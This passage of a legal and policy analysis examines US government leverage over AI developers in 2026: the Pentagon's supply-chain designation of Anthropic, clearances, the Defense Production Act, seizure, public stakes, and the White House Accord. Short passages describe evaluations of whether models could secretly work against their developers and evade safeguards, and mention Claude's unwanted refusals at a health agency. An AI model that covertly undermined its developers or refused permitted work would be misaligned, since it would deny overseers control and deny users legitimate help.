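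This argument avoids the main weakness that Lin found in the government's case, that Anthropic cannot alter a model after delivery, because the manipulation would happen in training. The evidence that such training had harmed the military is weaker. Katsas noted that Claude had refused tasks for government users, but the refusals that Lin describes took place at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked to fix the refusals. Katsas also cited a dispute over the use of Claude in an overseas military operation. In what appears to be the same dispute, according to Lin, an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about the use, and Amodei then told the Pentagon he had no objection.

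Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, relying on the rule that a general phrase at the end of a statutory list takes its meaning from the items before it. Because this list begins with sabotage and malicious functions, she argued, "otherwise manipulate" should mean something hostile or deceptive. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

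Henderson's argument is stronger, although the majority can point out that the list also includes extracting data, which need not be malicious. Every software company arranges how its own product works, so a definition that covers all such arranging covers every software company, and Congress would have had no reason to mention sabotage or malice. National Law Review gives the example of a supplier that can push updates to its software. Every leading AI developer also trains its models to refuse some requests, so under this ruling the Pentagon could call any of them a supply chain risk if it could defend its other findings.

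The D.C. Circuit also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. It saw no link between the company's advocacy and its exclusion, because the Pentagon had worked with Anthropic through years of such advocacy and broke with it only over the contract. The court accepted that the Pentagon needed to act quickly and could hear Anthropic's objections afterwards. That urgency is hard to reconcile with the 180 days the Pentagon gave itself to remove Claude, though replacing software during a war takes time.

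The two rulings are compatible in how they read the statutes. Katsas accepted that Lin could reasonably find no bad motive, and said section 4713, unlike section 3252, does not require one. The rulings conflict on why the government acted, and each explanation is probably partly right. The refusal to sign explains why the Pentagon stopped buying, but it doesn't explain why the president banned Claude at agencies that do no military work, or why Hegseth tried to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor. Anger at the company's public stand explains those measures better. Lin had those measures to consider, while the D.C. Circuit had only the narrower designation.

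### After the rulings

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to reconsider its ruling, before either the same panel or the full court. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports the company's argument that the panel turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could apply to every government contractor. Anthropic also argues that the ruling conflicts with the court's own precedents on due process. In August, for example, the court held that the Pentagon should have heard from Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker, before labelling it a Chinese military company.

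The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). A full rehearing requires a majority vote of the court's active judges, and whoever loses can ask the Supreme Court to take the case. The government had also appealed against Lin's March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

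The dispute showed no sign of being settled in late November. On November 20, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk, in remarks reposted by Freedom Bunker's *Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. His complaint covered much more than the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, which Lin found were the only ones still in dispute.

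Meanwhile the rest of the government has bought more from Anthropic. On 27 October the company announced an agreement to sell Claude at a 40% discount through the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for federal agencies. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* reports the company's unverified claim that weekly users of its government product have increased about eightfold since February. Even the Pentagon did not break with Anthropic completely. According to press reports that Lin cites, the NSA, which is part of the department, deployed Anthropic's Mythos in the spring, about a month after Hegseth called the company a security risk.

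Investors do not seem to have minded the designation much either. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. But Lin had blocked the wider ban by then, so the listing is weak evidence of how Anthropic would have fared if Hegseth had been able to enforce it.

The Pentagon got more from Anthropic through ordinary bargaining, backed by the prospect of more military work, than through the ban. Bargaining led the company to drop its other restrictions in the autumn of 2025, before anyone threatened it with a designation. The Pentagon has not changed the company's position on surveillance or autonomous weapons.

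### What other developers accepted

Hegseth told Amodei at their February meeting that the department had "many other vendors" that had never raised such concerns. Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* records that four American companies, including Anthropic, signed agreements of up to $200 million each in July 2025. By 1 May 2026 the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on its classified systems. Hegseth's January order required an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract, so these companies presumably accepted one, though their contracts may also contain assurances about particular uses.

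OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. Sam Altman said that the deal included OpenAI's principles against domestic mass surveillance and in favour of human responsibility for the use of force, and that the Pentagon already reflected these in law and policy. If so, OpenAI got wording close to what Anthropic wanted, but the two approaches differ in who can hold the Pentagon to it. A company that writes its own prohibition can object when the government breaks it, even if the government's lawyers have found the use lawful, while one that accepts all lawful uses and notes that the law forbids mass surveillance depends on those lawyers and on Congress not changing the law. According to a leaked memo that the government quoted in court, Amodei told his staff that the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal was "safety theater", though he was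 not a neutral judge of a rival that had just replaced Anthropic.

The Pentagon had bargaining power largely because developers were competing with each other. It could manage without Anthropic because others would sell to it. If all of them had insisted on the same limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept those limits, do without the best models, or try to force a company to supply it.

The next developer to disagree with the Pentagon also knows what happened to Anthropic. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports that Anthropic makes the same point in its request for a rehearing. No one can count the restrictions that other companies might have asked for but didn't.

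### Facility clearances

A contract for classified work gives the government a say in who owns and manages the supplier. The supplier first needs a *facility clearance*, the government's approval to handle classified information. An agency, or a contractor that already has a clearance, must sponsor the supplier for work that requires access to such information.

The Pentagon's security agency cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after an 18-month process, while the company's terms already included the restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Lin took this as a sign that the Pentagon had not seen the restrictions as a security risk. The point is fair but limited, because a clearance review mainly assesses whether a company can keep secrets, not whether its product will do everything a commander wants.

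The review looks closely at foreign ownership. A company must report foreign holdings of 5% or more of its shares, foreign citizens among its directors and senior managers, and large shares of revenue from abroad. If foreign influence could put secrets at risk, the company has to limit it, and the conditions get stricter as the foreign stake grows:

- If a foreign shareholder has no right to a board seat, the board may only need to pass a resolution that keeps the shareholder away from classified work.
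- If it does have that right, the company usually signs a security agreement and adds directors whom the government has approved.
- If it controls the company, it may have to hand its votes to cleared American citizens, who then run the business largely without it.

The foreign-ownership rules for cleared companies matter to the industry because sovereign wealth funds from the Gulf and Singapore have invested in leading American developers. Most of these stakes are small and would bring only light conditions. Unlike CFIUS's investment screening, a review under these rules can begin without a new deal, and a cleared company must keep reporting changes in its ownership. This reporting is harder for a listed company, which cannot choose who buys its shares.

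The government also vets the people in charge. The company's most senior manager, the chair of its board and the officials responsible for security each need a personal clearance at the same level as the company's. Other directors don't need one if the board formally excludes them from classified matters. So if the government refused to clear a chief executive, the company would have to replace them, reorganise or give up its classified work. Large firms often reorganise in advance by putting this work in a subsidiary with its own cleared managers.

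### Personal clearances and *Egan*

Employees who handle secrets need personal clearances too. Investigators look into their finances, foreign contacts, drug use and criminal records, and the government keeps checking after it has cleared them. Only US citizens can normally get a clearance, which rules out many researchers at the leading laboratories.

A 1988 Supreme Court decision, *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, leaves someone who loses a clearance with little recourse. Thomas Egan worked at a submarine base. The Navy refused him a clearance, citing his criminal record and past drinking problems, and then dismissed him because his job required one. He appealed to the board that hears federal employees' complaints, but the Supreme Court held that the board could review only whether the Navy had followed the proper procedure, not whether its judgment about Egan was right. The Court reasoned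 that nobody has a right to a clearance, and that deciding whether to trust a person with secrets means predicting their behavior, which is a job for the executive branch.

*Egan* leaves room for some review of clearance decisions. Congress can provide for more review if it says so clearly. In *Webster v. Doe*, also from 1988, the Supreme Court let a dismissed CIA employee bring constitutional claims. Lower courts have since disagreed about whether people can bring such claims over clearance decisions.

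*Egan* concerned an individual, but judges would probably be just as reluctant to second-guess the government about a company's clearance. If the Pentagon had withdrawn Anthropic's clearance instead of designating the company a supply chain risk, Anthropic would have had a harder case. Lin could set aside the designation because Congress had defined a supply chain risk and laid down steps for finding one. A judge has much less law to apply when the question is whether officials trust somebody. But withdrawing the clearance would have ended only Anthropic's own classified work, and other defence contractors could have kept using Claude for everything else.

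### Avoiding clearances

Clearance rules cover a developer's ownership and top management, and the people, rooms and computers it uses for classified work. They do not cover how it trains or sells its commercial models. A company with a Top Secret clearance can train a larger model, use it internally and release it to the public without asking the security agency, as long as no classified information is involved.

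A developer that dislikes the conditions can avoid needing a clearance by declining classified work. One that already has a clearance can end its security agreement with 30 days' notice, though it must return or destroy the classified material and its employees must still keep the secrets they learned. Anthropic gets so little of its revenue from government agencies that the financial cost of leaving would be small, but a specialist military contractor could not afford to leave.

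Declining military work gives a developer less protection against a supply chain designation. Even if Anthropic had turned down every Pentagon contract, it could still have had defence contractors among its ordinary business customers, and the Pentagon could have used section 4713 to tell them to keep Claude out of their military work.

The June executive order may also make clearances harder to avoid. Even a developer that sells nothing to the military may need cleared staff to learn why its model met the NSA's classified threshold.

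## Compelling a company to work for the state, or taking it over

A developer can avoid clearance conditions by turning down classified work. Title I of the Defense Production Act (DPA) could remove that choice, because it lets the president make a company accept a government order. Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported that Hegseth threatened in February to use the act against Anthropic. By the end of that week, the administration had apparently dropped the threat in favour of designating the company a supply chain risk, according to Lawfare, a national security law site. As a result, no court has decided whether a president can use the act to change how a model behaves.

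### What a rated order requires

Title I contains two powers. The *priorities* power puts government orders ahead of a company's other work. The *allocations* power lets the president direct who gets materials, services and facilities, and on what conditions.

An agency uses the priorities power by placing a *rated order*, a contract that carries a priority rating, a delivery date and a signed statement that it serves national defence. There are two ratings. A DX order takes precedence over a DO order, and both take precedence over ordinary business. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, the process then runs as follows:

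1. The supplier has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order, and 10 for a DX order.
2. If it accepts, it must delay other customers where necessary to deliver on time. It can't charge the government more than it charges others for comparable work.
3. It passes the rating on to its own suppliers. A cloud company that rents servers to a developer would have to put the rated work first too.
4. Anyone who wilfully disobeys faces the same fine or prison term as for refusing to answer a DPA survey.

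In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) notes that agencies regularly use this power to buy software and IT services, and considers it well established. A rated order could require an AI developer to run the Pentagon's requests first when servers are busy, while still charging its usual price.

The allocations power is much broader and almost untested. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military appeals court, who says the government used it to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War but has barely used it since. The power covers facilities, which include data centres, so a president might try to use it to move computing capacity from one developer to another.

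To control a whole market, the president would first have to make two findings. Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes these as finding that a material is scarce and critical to defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting civilian supply. The briefing presents them as conditions for any use of Title I, but the statute attaches them to controlling the general distribution of a material, so an order to a single developer would probably not need them.

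### Whether an order could change a model

The regulations let a supplier reject a rated order if the buyer won't accept the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale or payment", or if the order is for something the supplier doesn't provide. The Commerce Department can override both grounds. How much these grounds protect a supplier depends on whether the government wants an existing product or a new one.

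If the Pentagon had ordered the existing Claude without the limits in Anthropic's contract, the government could have argued that it was changing only the terms of sale, not the model's weights or abilities, and that the allocations power allows this because it lets the president set conditions. Anthropic could have replied that the limits are part of the service, that it sells Claude to nobody without them, and that the government was therefore demanding a new product. Rozenshtein quotes Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who has studied how the act applies to AI, as saying that neither argument is "a slam dunk", but Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocations power favours the government.

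Anthropic had already loosened its terms for the military more than once, which helps the government here because it makes the limits look more like terms of sale than part of the product. Without the limits, the Pentagon would have received the same software it already had.

An order to retrain Claude so that it no longer refused certain tasks would be harder to defend. Baker says some agencies believe they can force companies to accept orders for things they don't ordinarily make, but he thinks Congress would have had to grant that power clearly. Courts are also sceptical when officials claim vast powers from vague wording, a principle known as the *major questions doctrine*. The Supreme Court had recently relied on it to strike down most of the Trump administration's emergency tariffs. The government's best reply is that the DPA defines "services" to include developing critical technology.

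Rozenshtein compares such an order with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on an 18th-century law that lets courts issue orders in support of their own proceedings. A magistrate judge in New York refused, saying the government wanted authority that Congress had chosen not to give it. The DPA is a stronger basis because Congress wrote it to compel companies. A developer that already sells versions of a model with different safeguards would also find it harder to argue that another version is a new product. Anthropic has sold one underlying model as both Fable and Mythos since June.

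The government would have a reasonable chance of removing contractual limits but a poor chance of forcing a company to retrain its model. The government might not need to win either case. Bullock expects that a developer would obey under protest, because disobedience is a crime, and ask a judge to suspend the order within days. A company may also agree to the government's terms to avoid the order and the court case.

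### A law that keeps expiring

The act's temporary titles will lapse on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends them. They were due to end on 30 September, but a stopgap funding law moved the date (Congressional Record, 2026). President Trump signed that law on 2 September, according to Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four provisions that don't expire, including the review of foreign investments and the protection from lawsuits for companies that obey orders under the act.

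Congress has renewed the act at least 53 times since 1950, but let it lapse from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new rated contracts. They can arguably still place orders under existing ones, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. If a developer had no rated contract when the act lapsed, agencies could not issue it one until Congress renewed the act.

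Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) expected Congress to meet the December deadline with a large year-end package, another short extension, or a mixture of the two. The pending DPA Modernization Act, which a House committee approved by 41 votes to 0 in April, would extend the DPA to September 2031 and limit Title I to national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. That limit would be weaker than it appears, because presidents declare national emergencies themselves and dozens are usually in force at once.

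Recent presidents have mostly used the act to pay companies rather than compel them. On 22 October Trump invoked it to fund oil production and refining, according to Reuters' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. The Pentagon has requested about $30.4 billion in DPA funding for 2027. A developer short of electricity or chips might welcome some of that money, even if it came with conditions.

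### Emergency economic powers and secrecy orders

Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the president can declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, then block or regulate dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. He could, for example, freeze a foreign investor's shares in a developer or stop an American cloud company from serving a Chinese one. The act doesn't let him order a developer to build something for the Pentagon. He can confiscate only foreign property, and only during armed hostilities or after an attack. The act also exempts informational materials, which is partly why federal judges blocked Trump's attempt to ban TikTok in 2020.

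Foreign funds own small stakes in leading American developers, so a president might claim that foreigners have an interest in everything those companies own. A court would probably resist letting the president use a small foreign shareholding to control a whole company.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government order patent applicants to keep their inventions secret. The patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the office must withhold the patent and issue a secrecy order. Orders last a year but can be renewed, and several thousand are in force at any time. Violating an order is punishable by up to two years in prison. Inventors who comply can claim compensation for the damage an order causes them.

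Such an order could stop a developer from publishing a new training method, but it couldn't make the developer hand over a model or stop a training run. A developer can also avoid the act by keeping its methods as trade secrets instead of applying for patents.

### Seizure, compensation and speech

None of these laws lets the president take over an American developer, and the courts could block a president who tried to do so without a statute. In April 1952, during the Korean War, Truman seized the steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies sued, and less than two months later the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In 1947, Congress had considered a power to seize plants in labour disputes and decided against it.

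A president who sent officials into a developer's data centres on his own authority would probably lose in court for the same reason. But winning might help the developer less than it helped the steel companies. A judge can order the government to return a steel mill. If officials had copied a model's weights before the ruling, a judge could order them to delete the copies, but the developer would have trouble proving that they had done so.

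Congress could authorise a seizure in advance. The original DPA let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that title to expire in 1953. The Selective Service Act of 1948 still lets the president take possession of a plant if its manufacturer refuses a compulsory order for goods that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces. That wording poorly fits a general-purpose model that hundreds of millions of people can use, though it might better fit a special military version.

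Even with a statute, the government would have to pay for a company it took over, and only Congress could provide the money. The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation, normally the market value, when the state takes private property. Temporary control can also count as a taking. In 1951 the Supreme Court held that the government owed money to the owner of a coal mine that officials had run for a few months during the Second World War. AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026) put Anthropic's recent valuation at $965 billion. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) put the administration's request for ordinary defence funding for 2027 at $1.1 trillion, so buying the whole company at that valuation would cost nearly as much.

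The First Amendment might also stop the government from dictating how a model behaves. If training a model to refuse certain requests is an editorial choice, an order to remove the refusals could force the developer to express views it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that a platform's choices about which posts to show can be protected expression, though several justices questioned how far that protection extends to algorithms. In May 2025, in a case about the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold at that stage that a chatbot's output is speech.

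The objection looks even weaker for a military model. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court let Congress require universities to admit military recruiters to their law schools or lose federal funding, reasoning that nobody would mistake the recruiters' message for the schools' own. A retrained Claude on a classified network would have no public audience that could mistake its output for the company's own speech. The objection would be much stronger against an order to change the public version's answers about politics.

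### From conditions to shares

A government can gain much of an owner's control over a company without buying or seizing it. In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke argued that the United States was unlikely to nationalise AI laboratories outright. They argued that it would instead gain control gradually by combining policy measures, such as security requirements and oversight of development, while the companies stayed private.

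Much of what happened in 2026 fits that forecast. Officials chose which customers could have a model, got early access to new models and negotiated promises about future releases. The forecast was less accurate in expecting government influence to accumulate gradually. Officials gained influence quickly, but the Commerce Department withdrew its controls on Anthropic after 18 days, and a court struck down one of the Pentagon's two designations. Few of the changes would bind a developer under another administration.

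Owning shares would last longer, but it doesn't necessarily give a government more control. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take a 9.9% stake in Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly by converting grants already promised to the company. The government got no board seat and no special right to information, and it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. These terms allow less pressure on Intel than Trump had applied two weeks before the deal, when he publicly demanded that its chief executive resign. The chief executive stayed, and Intel gave up the shares.

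The US government gained more control over US Steel without investing in it. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company in June 2025, the government insisted on a *golden share*, a special share that carries vetoes instead of a normal claim on profits. The president can use it to stop US Steel from moving its headquarters or shifting production abroad, for example. A golden share in an AI developer could carry a veto over releasing a model or selling its weights. But the government got this one because Nippon needed its approval for the takeover, and a developer that needs no such approval could refuse.

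Williams (2026) reports in *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies* that a Senate defence panel proposed limits on the Pentagon's direct investments, along with an oversight board and briefings for Congress. The DPA Modernization Act would also set rules for buying shares with DPA money.

### A public half of the AI industry

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to own far more. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced in June 2026, would impose a one-time 50% tax, paid in shares, on AI companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would manage and vote the shares. Shortly before he introduced the bill, PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes in AI* reported that the government would also have equal representation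 on each board.

Sanders estimates that the fund would hold nearly $7 trillion and pay an annual dividend of 5%:

$7 trillion × 5% = $350 billion

$350 billion ÷ 340 million people = about $1,030 each

A half share worth $7 trillion implies that the companies are worth about $14 trillion in total. Specialist AI developers are worth far less than that, so the estimate must include larger companies such as Google and Microsoft. The dividend is also a problem. TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*, a story from the news agency AFP, describes both OpenAI and Anthropic as loss-making. If the companies didn't pay dividends, the fund would have to find the cash elsewhere or sell shares, and each sale would reduce its votes.

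With exactly half the votes and half the board, the commission could block a decision but couldn't force one through if the other owners were united against it. The bill would give the government a lasting veto but less power to direct the companies. It would also give the government a financial interest in selling AI, because officials who withdrew a dangerous model would reduce the value of the public's shares. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which Sanders cites as an example, avoids much of this conflict by owning no more than 10% of any public company.

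The companies would certainly sue. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the government had taken property when it made raisin growers hand over part of their crop without paying them, and owners would argue that a compulsory transfer of shares is also a taking. Sanders would defend the transfer as a tax, which needs no compensation. His opponents could answer that the Constitution requires Congress to divide any direct tax other than an income tax among the states by population, which would be unworkable for a tax on shares.

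AFP gave the bill "virtually no chance" of passing. Democrats have since won both houses of Congress, but Sanders would have to reintroduce it in January, and Trump could veto it. According to AFP, Trump's officials have also discussed public stakes but disagree about the form they should take. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would put the shares into investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick prefers a sovereign wealth fund. Neither plan, as AFP describes it, would give the government half the votes.

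### Whether the staff would stay

A government that took over a frontier AI developer would get its chips and model weights. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, who worked on the technical side of a frontier developer, argues that these would soon lose much of their value. He imagines the government making Anthropic remove a model's refusals. Staff stop working late and start putting things in writing to protect themselves. A few senior researchers leave, and their teams have to reorganise. Investors then lose confidence, and the government has to prop up the company, getting board seats and tighter security in return. It ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind its rivals.

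This is a thought experiment, but the part about staff is plausible. California doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and many senior researchers are rich enough to leave without another job. Anthropic began when senior employees left OpenAI over disagreements about safety. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back within five days.

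The part about investors has held up less well, since Anthropic's conflict with the Pentagon did not spoil its stock market listing. But the government had not tried to run Anthropic, so this is only a partial test.

The law gives the government little power over individual researchers. The DPA's priorities power doesn't cover employment contracts, and the Thirteenth Amendment forbids forced labour. A president could order Anthropic to deliver a model, but couldn't order its engineers to keep working there.

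The US government has nevertheless taken over or directed industries in wartime without losing the people who ran them. It took over the railways in December 1917, during the First World War, and operated them until March 1920, and the railwaymen kept working. In the Second World War it usually left companies under their own managers and told them what to make. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford for the atomic bomb project, in return for its costs plus a one-dollar fee. At Los Alamos, the government got many of the country's best physicists to work in isolation and under military security.

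Those physicists are the closest precedent for AI researchers, because their knowledge was scarce and the project could not have succeeded without them. Most of them wanted to build the bomb before Germany did, and many left soon after the war. Railwaymen had less reason to leave, since the government controlled most of the jobs in their trade. AI researchers could move to another American developer or go abroad, unless the government took over the whole industry, and even then they could still retire.

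A government that wanted Anthropic's researchers to build weapons would therefore need most of them to agree with the purpose, though it would depend on them less if AI systems came to do more of the research. It would need few of them to keep an existing model running or to shut a project down. If it wanted to stop dangerous research, losing the staff would matter only if they resumed it elsewhere.

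## Pressing companies without a legal order

Officials often get what they want from a company by asking for it. Americans call this *jawboning*, a term from when presidents pressed steelmakers and unions to hold down prices and wages. The company can legally refuse, but the people who ask also grant export licences, award contracts and open investigations, so executives have to consider how a refusal might affect their other dealings with the government. OpenAI faced that choice in June, when the government asked it to release GPT-5.6 in stages.

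### The 2023 commitments

On 21 July 2023 the Biden White House announced voluntary safety commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023), the companies promised to have independent experts do some of their security testing, to share information about risks with governments and each other, and to invest in defences against hackers and disloyal insiders. O'Brien and Miller noted at the time that nobody had settled who would audit the companies or hold them to account.

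Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. By then Biden had built his executive order on the commitments, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). The companies had promised to share information, and the order's reporting rules then required the largest developers to do so. Companies that make voluntary commitments may therefore be helping to shape later legal requirements.

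It is hard to tell how well the companies kept their promises, and the commitments gave no official the job of checking. Researchers later scored all sixteen on the public evidence, and the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, each got at least 60%. But the average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. Some of those companies may have protected their weights well without disclosing how.

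### The White House Accord

President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft, which had both made the 2023 commitments, are missing. Each signatory promised four things:

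1. Internal controls will monitor its models' abilities and alignment (whether they do what their developers intend) during training and deployment, and will keep them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team will check that these controls work and fix them if they don't.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator will assess them too.
4. An independent committee of the board will oversee all this and receive the reports.

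The Accord creates no legal duties. It also establishes no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with the companies over regulating them. The signatories did accept that it may make sense to turn the promises into law "over time".

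A public promise can still get a company into legal trouble. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that misleads its customers. A signatory that advertised an independent audit and never had one would risk FTC action. The FTC would struggle to build a case on a vaguer promise, such as one to monitor alignment.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which creates an antitrust risk. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) warns of this risk and mentions that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development. A statute would remove much of the risk, since competitors who obey the same law aren't conspiring, so the companies have a selfish reason to want the legislation that the Accord puts off.

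On the same day, Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" and asking for a draft legal definition of the new term within 60 days. The order gives officials no power over developers, but Congress could later use the definition to decide which companies a law covers.

### Clayton's task force

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which now follows up on the Accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it. He is a Wall Street lawyer who once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission and has no background in the technology industry, according to AFP's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). He shares the leadership with Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon;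 and Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff.

The force has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to review the risks of AI and the laws that already apply to it. Under its charter, it must address threats without overregulating, and Clayton had rejected a pause in developing more advanced models a few days before his appointment, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, which relays reports by the Wall Street Journal and CNBC.

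Trump created the force to coordinate policy, but its leaders have considerable powers in their other jobs. Ferguson's agency can investigate the signatories, and Michael has a say in what the Pentagon buys from them. An executive who gets a call about the company's progress on the Accord will find it hard to ignore these powers, even if the caller never mentions them.

On 3 December the force met the signatories and agreed dates with them. The companies are to have an internal team and an external auditor by 31 December, but according to CNA they have until 31 January to adopt minimum standards for their internal controls. An auditor could therefore start a month before the company has adopted the standards it will be audited against.

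### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done since

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models and will publish its risk assessments of the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. It first cites a pledge that Amodei made on 12 September, and then the Accord, which he signed more than two weeks later.

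OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, each has its own task:

- Apollo Research will test whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards.
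- Goodfire will analyse models while they are still in training.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

This is more than outsiders usually get to see, but less than Sam Altman promised in September, when he said that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve the company before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that such arrangements have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen them.

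OpenAI wrote only that the assessments "also support" its commitments under the Accord. ITPro read this as an admission that political pressure had forced the company to act, but the wording doesn't go that far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks nobody was forcing the company. He finds it plausible that OpenAI has met the Accord's terms, and notes that its announcement left out Altman's stronger pledge. If he is right, the Accord may have weakened the outcome a little by giving OpenAI an easier promise to keep.

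### The FTC inquiry

An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September, the day after the signing, that the commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. Axios reported that the inquiry was already several weeks old. So the government was collecting promises from these companies while the FTC was investigating them. The head of the FTC soon became a leader of the body that follows up on those promises.

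The FTC can ask a court to enforce its demands for documents and testimony, but much of the pressure from an investigation comes long before a court is involved. A company has to pay lawyers, search its files and tell investors about the risk, even if the commission never brings a case. Most companies that do face a case settle, often by accepting an order that lasts 20 years and requires regular outside assessments. In 2021 the commission made the photo app Everalbum delete facial-recognition models built with users' pictures. A settlement with a frontier developer could make promises like the Accord's binding, though the commission would first need evidence of an unfair or deceptive practice.

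The commission's freedom to pick its targets has limits. In August 2025 a federal judge blocked its demand for documents from Media Matters, a left-leaning watchdog that had criticised Musk's social network, ruling that the demand was probably retaliation for the group's speech. No comparable sign of a political motive has emerged in the AI inquiry, which covers both friends and critics of the administration.

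### Reinstating Nvidia's chief executive

Nvidia mainly supplies chips to developers, but it provides a striking recent example of informal pressure. On 17 November 2026, after Jensen Huang resigned, the chairman, Harvey Jones, said the directors did not intend to bring Huang back. Five days later they voted unanimously to do so, according to a company filing described in IBTimes UK's *Trump Reportedly Joined NVIDIA Board Call*.

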